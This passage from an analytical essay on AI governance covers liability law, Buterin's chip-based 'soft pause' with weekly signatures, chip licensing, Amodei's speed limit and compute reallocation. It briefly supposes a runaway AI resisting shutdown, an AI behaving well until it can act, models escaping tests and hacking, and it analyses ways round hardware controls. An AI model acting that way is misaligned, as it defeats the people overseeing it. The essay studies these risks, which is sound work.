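The user would lose everything in an accident, but at odds of 1 in 1,000 the expected loss is only $200 a year. Making the small deployer liable doesn't solve the problem either. In this example, the safeguard starts to pay for itself once the liable party has about $22 million to lose ($20,000 divided by 0.0009, the reduction in risk). The liable party must therefore be much richer than the typical user, but doesn't have to be able to cover the whole $100 million.

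Buterin thought people overstate this problem. Some users are too poor to be worth suing, but the average customer of an AI developer isn't, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers from being sued. A hospital with $200 million in assets would save the full $90,000, so it would pay for the safeguard. This works if every customer gets the same product, but if the developer also sells a cheaper version without the safeguard, the user in the first row will buy that one. Buterin accepted that the objection was valid and that someone in the chain with enough money must have a reason to take care.

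The usual legal tool for this is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties and leaves those parties to divide the cost among themselves. The institute's model bill would authorize it for everyone in a frontier model's supply chain. Users would also remain liable, which matters when only they can take the precaution, such as reading an agent's plan before approving it.

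Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This would give businesses a reason to avoid models from companies that victims couldn't sue.

### Damages after a catastrophe

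No court will award damages after human extinction, so the threat of liability gives a company no financial reason to guard against it. Extinction is the worst of the possible harms and was the reason for discussing regulation.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the best-developed reply. Daniel Filan, interviewing him in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), introduced him as a specialist in climate change law. His proposal resembles the carbon price that Nielsen had in mind, since it charges companies for a risk they impose on others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes adding punitive damages, paid on top of the victim's loss, in smaller accidents, so that companies face liability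 for the catastrophic risk while lawsuits are still possible.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance each year of a small accident that costs $50 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $5 million a year from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Under ordinary damages, the developer would pay only for the accident. To make the developer pay for both risks, a court would add $1 billion of punitive damages after a small accident, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion comes to $100 million a year.

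These numbers also show two problems with the proposal. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Even $1 billion is twenty times the $50 million of actual harm, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists limits on punitive damages as one of two shortcomings of current law. Courts would probably need a new statute before they could apply his formula.

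Companies could also respond by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. In the example, a developer that cut the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1% would reduce its expected punitive damages from $100 million to $10 million a year, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. There would also be fewer small accidents to serve as warnings. The replies to readers under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledge that this is a real danger. The suggested remedy is to set punitive damages according to how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This is right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that AI researchers dispute.

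### Proof, insurance and small companies

Weil also objects that current law requires provable negligence. A victim has to show that the company took less care than it reasonably should have, which is difficult when even experts disagree about what reasonable care for a frontier model involves. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, because such activities are uncommon and create large risks even when done carefully. Buterin did not say which standard he wanted. The choice affects his four parties differently, since strict liability seems reasonable for the developer of a dangerous model but harsh for the owner of a hacked server.

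Strict liability doesn't make causation easier to prove. If a group releases a virus, investigators may never find out whether a chatbot gave the decisive advice, or which chatbot it was. The European proposal described below would have addressed this by letting courts presume causation in some cases and order companies to hand over evidence. Suing the user avoids part of the problem, because what a person did is usually easier to prove than where they learned to do it.

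Insurance is another way to make sure money is available. In a talk that Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil combined strict liability with a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. Insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect models and charge more for risky ones.

Insurers may also refuse to cover a risk they can't price. If insurance is compulsory, a refusal amounts to a ban, and a government that doesn't want a ban will be under pressure to limit the liability. This happened with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total of the two. The industry went ahead, and the public bore the risk of any damage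 above the cap.

Liability can burden small companies because even a lawsuit without merit costs money to defend. Buterin warned against putting liability everywhere and wanted to preserve the freedom of "the little guy" to innovate without fear of lawsuits. The simplest protection is to apply the rules only to large developers, as most of the American proposals do. But that requires defining a large developer, which brings back the thresholds that Buterin disliked in SB 1047. I think this is the main weakness in his claim that liability avoids overfitting, because the exemptions can go out of date even though the general principle that people pay for the harm they cause does not.

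Legal scholars also disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem that companies create risks for other people without bearing the full cost. It also leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know more about their models than regulators do. Like Weil, Buterin would start with liability. But he called both liability and his fallback, limits on hardware, stopgaps, because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will run on a laptop about five years later. At that point, the only party left to sue may be a user who cannot pay damages.

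### What lawmakers have done

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, three months before the restatement. In his veto message, he made much the same criticism as Buterin. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law replaced the training-cost threshold with one of 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that computing power, so it would have fallen below the new threshold too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026),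 the Carnegie Endowment's November report on the law, argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same elements of transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws do little of what Buterin asked for. *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the three states cap total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million. Under such a cap, the developer in the table above would expect to pay at most $3,000 a year and would not buy the safeguard.

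The European Union came closer to a real liability law but withdrew the proposal. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have eased the burden of proof for victims, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the directive, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

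The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The US vice president, JD Vance, had just attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page notes that a parliamentary committee had called it premature and unnecessary. Europeans will still have some protection from a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026.

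In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). By autumn 2026, however, most new US proposals would have made lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described a draft from Representative Lori Trahan to help third parties sue the developers of AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that a bipartisan group of senators wanted civil and criminal liability for both makers and users, partly in response to cyberattacks by rogue agents. The senators' proposal is closer to Buterin's scheme because it includes users.

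The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious liability clause of the three main frontier AI bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as when a model escapes a test and hacks a stranger's computers. Buterin would hold the user liable first, but the two approaches are compatible, because a user who orders a crime is responsible for an intended action, while the Act covers unintended ones.

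As of 4 December 2026, the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the bill's biggest problem is time, since most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027 and the liability clause were among the delayed measures, developers would first face the new rule in mid-2028, about a year and a half before superintelligence arrives in Buterin's least convenient world.

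## An emergency cut in computing power

Liability works slowly, through lawsuits and insurance. If it proved too weak, Buterin's fallback was a soft pause, which would cut the world's computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years. Governments would prepare for it in calm times and use it only at a critical moment.

Buterin had in mind an emergency in which an AI close to superintelligence starts doing things that risk catastrophic damage. He argued that having ten to a hundred times less compute could easily decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast fight with the people trying to stop it. But he did not say which acts would count as warning signs, who would look for them or how sure anyone would have to be. An AI clever enough to be dangerous might also behave well until it was ready to act, and then nobody would see a sign in time. It would probably be safer to base the decision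 on something people can measure beforehand, such as how much of a company's research its AI can do alone.

### Three signatures a week

A government could cut compute by registering all large AI machines, checking where they are and ordering their owners to switch them off. Buterin mentioned proposals of this kind but was more interested in machines that stop by themselves unless they have permission to continue. His design works like this:

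1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in all industrial AI hardware, the kind that fills data centres. The chip stores the public keys of three major international bodies. A public key is a number that lets anyone check a signature but doesn't let them forge one.
2. Once a week, each body uses its own secret key to sign a permission for AI hardware to run. At least one of the three bodies must have no military ties.
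3. The owner of a machine downloads the signatures, and the trusted chip checks them.
4. If all three are valid, the machine runs for another week. If any is missing, it stops.

Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* described the requirement as "up to three" signatures, which would let one friendly body keep every machine running. Buterin's version requires every body to sign, so any one of them could stop all the machines by refusing.

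Each week's signatures apply to every machine, so a body cannot shut down its enemies' machines without shutting down its friends' machines too. The three bodies could still try to cheat by secretly giving the signatures to a favoured army and telling everyone else that there were none. As an optional protection against this, Buterin suggested that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, where any owner could copy them.

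He wanted this all-or-nothing rule partly to prevent military exemptions, which the trusted chip has no way to make.

Machines with the trusted chip therefore either run at full power or stop completely. The 1 to 10% of computing power left after a cut would come from machines without the chip, including laptops and gaming computers. Buterin left these out because he did not want kill switches in people's own computers or harsh measures against small countries. He also expected that having to go online every week would be enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. The three bodies could make a milder cut by signing only one week in ten, though the machines would run at full power during that week.

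A complete stop would shut off the AI that hospitals and banks use along with the AI that people fear, and the disruption would grow as more of the economy came to rely on AI. The stop could also take up to seven days, because a machine that has just received its signatures can run that long without new ones. That is a long time in a fast-moving conflict. Daily signatures would shorten the wait, but a data centre that lost its internet connection for a day would then shut down by accident.

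### How many years a cut would undo

A 90% cut divides compute by 10, and a 99% cut divides it by 100. How far this sets AI back depends on how fast its resources have been growing. If a resource grows g-fold each year, dividing it by c undoes log(c)/log(g) years of growth.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold. It also estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes about a third as much compute as it did the year before.

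| What grows | Growth per year | Years undone by a 90% cut | Years undone by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Capacity and efficiency combined | 9.9-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The combined figure is the best guide, because a cut removes chips but not what researchers have learned about using them. At that rate, a 90% cut sets the world back one year and a 99% cut two. If the three bodies stopped signing in January 2027, even the larger cut would leave developers with about the resources they had when Buterin published the restatement, counting better algorithms. Models that companies had already trained would still exist, but far fewer copies could run at once.

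The cut would also weaken as training became more efficient. Efficiency gains of 3-fold a year come to 9-fold over two years, which almost cancels a 90% cut. Developers could then train nearly the same models at the end of the pause as just before it began. After a 99% cut, they would still have only about one-eleventh of the effective computing power they started with. Buterin treated 90 to 99% as a single range, although its two ends would have quite different effects over two years.

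The efficiency figure is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen, so a tenfold gain could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Gains would probably also slow during a pause, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains depend on large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. This supports Buterin's case for targeting hardware. He argued that AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach.

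Buterin didn't discuss the problem of restarting. If factories kept making chips at the usual rate during a two-year pause, the world would have about 11 times as many when the signatures resumed. Together with a 9-fold gain in efficiency, that would give developers nearly a hundred times the resources they had before the pause, within a week. The jump would be smaller in practice because companies would buy fewer chips that they couldn't use. But a sudden restart could still be more dangerous than the growth the pause interrupted, and a design that can only run all the machines or none has no good way to bring them back gradually.

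### What a year or two is worth

In the earlier example of the readiness gap, defences needed ten years and AI was five years away. A two-year pause reduced the gap from five years to three, because the example counted a year of the pause like any other year. Buterin thinks it would count for far more. He wrote that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. (He also wrote that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", but the sentence only makes sense if he meant understated.)

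He gave no evidence for the figure of a hundred, but his plan can succeed with a much lower one. In the example, five years of defence work remain when the pause begins. People could finish it in two years by working 2.5 times as fast as usual, or in one year by working five times as fast.

The Covid vaccines are a real example of a speed-up on this scale. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. But the Covid vaccines came so quickly partly because scientists had spent many years researching coronaviruses and mRNA before the emergency. Air filtering may not speed up as much in an emergency, since training installers takes time even with more money.

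A soft pause would also take AI away from defenders, because the three bodies could not keep a vaccine laboratory's computers running while stopping everyone else's. A criminal could still run an open-weight model on a gaming computer. The pause would therefore help most with slow physical work such as ventilation, but it might set back cyber defence, which relies much more on AI.

### Chips that need permission

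Researchers had already worked out several ways to govern AI through its chips, and chip licensing is the closest to Buterin's proposal. In a 2024 report, James Petrie described AI chips that stop working unless they hold an up-to-date licence from a regulator. He thought a firmware update, which changes a device's low-level software, could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year, because chips such as Nvidia's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat it, but doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be hard.

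Location checks are simpler. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A government can use the check to learn roughly where a chip is, but the check doesn't by itself stop the chip from running.

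The most ambitious design is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out in 2025. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. Such rules might let a hospital run its models while blocking a giant training run, which would avoid much of the disruption of a soft pause.

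FlexHEG is much harder to build, because the second processor has to detect what kind of work the chip is doing. Buterin's trusted chip only has to check three signatures, so outsiders could inspect it more easily. The other designs also let whoever controls them treat owners differently from one another, which is useful in an emergency but is what Buterin wanted to prevent.

Very little of this was on the market at the start of 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional software that could check a chip's location but not switch the chip off. The Chip Security Act, introduced by US Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips under export controls. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. None of these measures would prevent a chip from running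 without permission. In November 2026, Krueger was still trying to persuade readers that stopping AI means targeting the chips (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026).

Nvidia has opposed going further. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way in. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there. Both worries apply to the soft pause. Anyone who could block a single signature could shut down most of the world's AI. Chinese buyers would know nobody could switch off only their machines, but they would still have to trust that the chip contained nothing else.

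The machines already in data centres are a further obstacle. Suppose that from a certain date every new industrial machine had the trusted chip, the world's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, and nobody retired old machines. The old machines would make up 30% of capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. A 90% cut would become possible after about two years and a 99% cut after nearly four.

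If the rule started in January 2027, the 99% version of the soft pause would be ready in late 2030, almost a year after superintelligence arrives in Buterin's least convenient world. Agreeing on the rule and designing the chip would take more time. A firmware update to existing machines would be easier to defeat, but it may be the only version that could be ready in time.

### Ways around the button

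A developer might try to continue training on consumer hardware, which the pause does not cover. A top gaming card does about a fifth as much computation as an H100, so replacing a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 500,000 cards. They would draw nearly 300 megawatts, and if they were in people's homes, slow internet connections would delay the training. Doing this secretly on a scale that mattered would be hard.

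Running a trained model is much easier than training one. Buterin called the pause a stopgap because he expected laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. For running models, that estimate looks too long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run open models that matched, on benchmarks, the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, and a gaming card is more powerful than most laptops, but these caveats are unlikely to account for the difference of about four years.

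Five years seems slightly too short for training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A fast gaming laptop might perform 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, or 1.6 × 10²¹ in a year of running continuously, which is about 13,000 times too few. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips provide 30% more computing for the same money each year, it would take about seven years before a laptop at the same price could train a comparable model in a year, assuming it has enough memory.

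Because of this difference, the button could stop a company from training the next model or running a million copies of the current one. But if the company has already published a dangerous model's weights, people may be able to run it at home within a year, and a pause would not stop them. Buterin wanted to use the pause to build lasting defences, since the button becomes less effective as consumer hardware improves. The line between industrial and consumer hardware also needs regular updating, for much the same reason that he criticised SB 1047's cost thresholds.

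An attacker might instead try to take control of the bodies that sign. Because all three must sign, an attacker could stop AI by controlling any one of them, but could keep it running over an objection only by controlling every body that refuses to sign. If each body has a 5% chance of falling under hostile control, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 14%, and the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If any two signatures were enough, an attacker would need two bodies for either purpose, and the chance that at least two fall under hostile control is about 0.7%.

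Requiring approval from all three bodies makes sense if a needless shutdown is much less harmful than an AI nobody can stop. It also gives each body enormous power to blackmail everyone else. Manufacturers could reduce that power by making the keys replaceable, but whoever could replace them could override the bodies.

Buterin's critics also doubted that anyone could impose the pause. In January 2025 one user called the plan naive because only military force could make the world switch off 90 to 99% of its compute, and that clearly wasn't going to happen. According to Coinlive, which relayed a report by the news site PANews, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He thought this one was easier than other pauses because the important decisions come before the dangerous period. Once the chips are in place, he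 argued, a country that wants to cheat can't secretly flip a few switches and has to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation.

This is a good answer to the worry that countries would cheat during a pause, but it is less convincing about why they would accept the chips in the first place. Buterin relied on random inspections to check that machines have them, but inspectors need a country's consent to enter its data centres. An army that knows three outside bodies could switch off its computers will probably demand unmodified machines long before any emergency. A government can tell a factory to leave the trusted chip out, even though the chip itself can't make exceptions. China also makes its own AI chips, so American export rules couldn't force the device on it. Even if the soft pause doesn't need soldiers to enforce it, the major powers would have to agree to it while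 the danger still looks distant.

### The slowdown plans of late 2026

By autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, was also calling for a slowdown. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a possible law. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give resident evaluators much the same access as employees. It would also regulate the pace of development and put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

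The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei pointed out that AI companies have used AI in small ways for years, such as writing code that filters data, so the law needs to draw a line somewhere. Under his proposal, a company that trains a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

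A waiting period slows the feedback from one model to the next but leaves all the chips running. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the delay may be shorter than the total time spent waiting. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time each measure would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Two other researchers there produced the estimate for compute reallocation, which caps the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

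| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days until AI reaches dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| Compute reallocation with a 15% cap | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

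Lifland's estimates were medians of very wide ranges. For the longer waiting period, he generously assumed that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. He still thought it worth doing, and saw the 14-day experiment as useful practice.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and slowing to 50, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, a small fraction of even the shortest soft pause.

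The larger delay comes from a plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November. Each company would log every job on its machines, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. The company would then move compute away from capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, the share of a company's compute used for this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

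Their estimate of a year is for a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. A company that went from 64% to 15% would cut its capabilities compute by a factor of 4.3. At Epoch's growth rate for total capacity, that would undo 1.2 years of growth, so the simple formula gives about the same estimate.

The plan has two large advantages over the soft pause. It could begin without new chips, and it lets companies keep selling their products, so businesses that rely on AI would still have it. But the auditors would have to find any compute that a company hid or misreported and decide what counts as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define. Checking whether a machine is on is much easier. I think reallocation is the better way to start slowing down and the soft pause makes more sense as a backup in case an AI is already out of control.

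Neither plan settles how much time people need. Larsen and Dean wrote that their year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

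Buterin had also come to favour slowing down before an emergency. In November, *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that he backed slowing the race to build data centres. Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he argued with only "medium confidence" against a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead of others and then pause among themselves. His own proposals still included cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

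## Who may hold the power to slow AI

The soft pause would let three international bodies switch off most of the world's AI, which is a lot of power to grant under a program meant to prevent its concentration. In the 2025 restatement, Buterin answered that limits on AI should bind everyone equally and that the parties should organize them together. In 2026 he defended much the same principle against people who share many of his fears about AI but would rather the most careful companies win the race.

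### What happens if one part is missing

Buterin wanted d/acc to combine decentralization, defense and support for acceleration. He explained why by describing what a program becomes when it drops one of them.

Decentralized acceleration without defence is roughly e/acc with power spread more widely. Some supporters call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin granted that this approach might stop one feared group from ruling the world. But if attack stays easier than defence, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and somebody may offer to protect everyone and then never give up power. Humanity could also lose control to AIs, even if the AIs have many owners.

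A hypothetical example shows how much the missing defence matters. Suppose 10 groups each have an AI that can design a plague, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one release is about 1%. With 1,000 groups, it is 63%. If vaccines and air filters stopped 99 out of 100 releases from spreading, the chance of a pandemic with 1,000 groups would fall to about 1%.

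Centrally controlled defence appeals to people who put safety above everything else. As an extreme case, Buterin quoted a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. The scenario comes from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what a civilization could do if it discovered an easy way to destroy itself, much like Nielsen's recipes for ruin. Buterin also objected to resistance to public scrutiny of foods and vaccines, which is helped by the habit of keeping methods secret. He considered this a milder kind of central control that people usually overlook.

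His reason for rejecting central control is that the centre is often the source of the danger, and his examples came from Covid:

- Several governments funded gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous or contagious in order to study them, and this research may have started the pandemic.
- The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.
- Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that may last for decades.

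The WHO example is the most convincing. In March 2020 the organisation told the public that Covid was not airborne, and it did not clearly say otherwise until December 2021. Meanwhile people disinfected their shopping when they should have opened windows. The gain-of-function example is much weaker because nobody has established where the virus came from. Operation Warp Speed is an example from the pandemic on the other side. The US government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had finished, a gamble few others could have afforded. But it did this by spending money, which is easier to reconcile with d/acc than giving orders.

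Defence without acceleration means slowing technology or economic growth. Buterin rejected it because delay does harm and cheats get ahead, though he thought restraint had made European food healthier than American food. The soft pause would slow technology and rely on central bodies, so it shares a feature with both of the defensive programs he rejected. Unlike them, it would end after a year or two and apply to everyone.

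### Equal limits or American terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a rival plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and wanted the United States to get there well before China. A long lead would leave time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for limits on AI. Aschenbrenner doubted that an earlier treaty would hold, because a country that broke it could pull ahead too quickly.

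Buterin described this as racing for a decisive advantage and then essentially forcing China to sign. He thought it could combine the flaws of a race, in which both sides have a reason to skimp on safety, with the flaws of centralization, because one government would end up with more power than any in history. He saw a similar attitude, which he summed up as "we trust our side, but not the other side", in export controls on chips. If people must accept limits, he wanted the limits to apply "on an equal footing" and countries to do the hard work of cooperating to set them up.

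Buterin's short summary leaves out what Aschenbrenner would offer China, which helps explain why China would sign. Buterin gives no comparable reason for China to accept his own limits, which both countries would have to agree to while each still thought it could win the race. However, a country that thinks it is losing may attack the leader's data centres before it is too late, a danger Aschenbrenner acknowledged.

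Equal limits can also have unequal effects. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. The soft pause would stop industrial machines completely, so each country would have to rely on consumer hardware, which China has in abundance. America would lose most of its advantage for as long as the pause lasted, whereas it would keep its five-to-one lead if each country cut its computing power by 95%. This might make China's government more willing to accept the plan and America's less willing.

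### Three bodies that can each refuse

The three signing bodies would have much less power than Bostrom's surveillance state or a country with a decisive lead. They could stop AI, but they couldn't use the chips to spy on anyone or to cut off an enemy's AI while leaving a friend's running.

In another respect, their power exceeds an ordinary veto. When a permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks a resolution, nothing changes, but under the soft pause, a body that does nothing for a week shuts down most of the world's AI. A deadlocked committee could cause this without anyone choosing it. To prevent such accidents, each body would probably tell its officials to sign every week unless they heard otherwise, which would give those officials much of the power.

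Buterin's Covid example is awkward for his design, because the WHO is the kind of major international body he might ask to sign. Any one of the three bodies can stop the machines by refusing to sign, so having three helps if they make their mistakes independently. If each has a 30% chance of missing a real danger, the chance that all three miss it is only 2.7%. But if they consult the same experts, they may all make the same mistake.

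Buterin did not name the bodies or explain who would appoint their members. Even good formal rules don't determine who has influence in practice. Ethereum has no owner, yet ForkLog has reported a complaint that power is concentrated around Buterin because his opinion determines the rules of the whole ecosystem.

The three bodies would concentrate power, though narrowly. That power would weaken as consumer hardware caught up, unless governments required the chips in laptops too. A permanent regulator that could license each model separately would be harder to reconcile with d/acc, because it could favour some companies over others.

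### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Many supporters of e/acc would rather nobody had the power to slow AI. Verdon, who runs the chip company Extropic, has argued for years that limits on AI would leave it in the hands of a few large companies and governments. He bases his e/acc philosophy on thermodynamics. In his view, life and civilization grow by capturing and using more energy, and intelligence helps them do this, so people should speed the process up.

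In their 2026 debate on the a16z crypto show, Buterin and Verdon discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration. The section on slowing AI down lasts about eight minutes, while the sections on open technology and on autonomous agents and artificial life last about 18 minutes each. They agree most about open technology, since both fear concentrated power and like AI that people can run on their own machines. They disagree more about artificial life, because Buterin wants developers to avoid building it.

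Verdon has a point about regulation, because rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies. The soft pause mostly avoids this problem by giving every machine the same signatures. His argument from thermodynamics is much less persuasive, because even if civilization tends to use more energy, it doesn't follow that humans will still be part of it.

### Racing ahead in order to pause late

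Around the start of November 2026, a dispute began among people who take the danger from AI seriously. Some of them wanted AI companies to stop even if nobody else did. Scott Alexander named this position SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") and argued against it in *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which any company worried about alignment must stop, whether or not it expects the race to continue. SURA also holds that the company's employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a country with the same worries should ban or heavily restrict AI even if its rivals race on.

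Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and he thinks people should try for it. But he considers it unlikely, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome comes from Plan C, his name for everything else. In Plan C, the companies that take alignment most seriously build a lead over the others. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause among themselves and use the lead to make one AI as safe as possible. They release it just before their less careful rivals catch up. Alexander argues that if these companies stop now, they ruin the fallback for a plan that will probably fail.

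In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) makes a similar argument in economic terms. Monitoring models and delaying risky ones costs money, which a company can afford to spend only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent.

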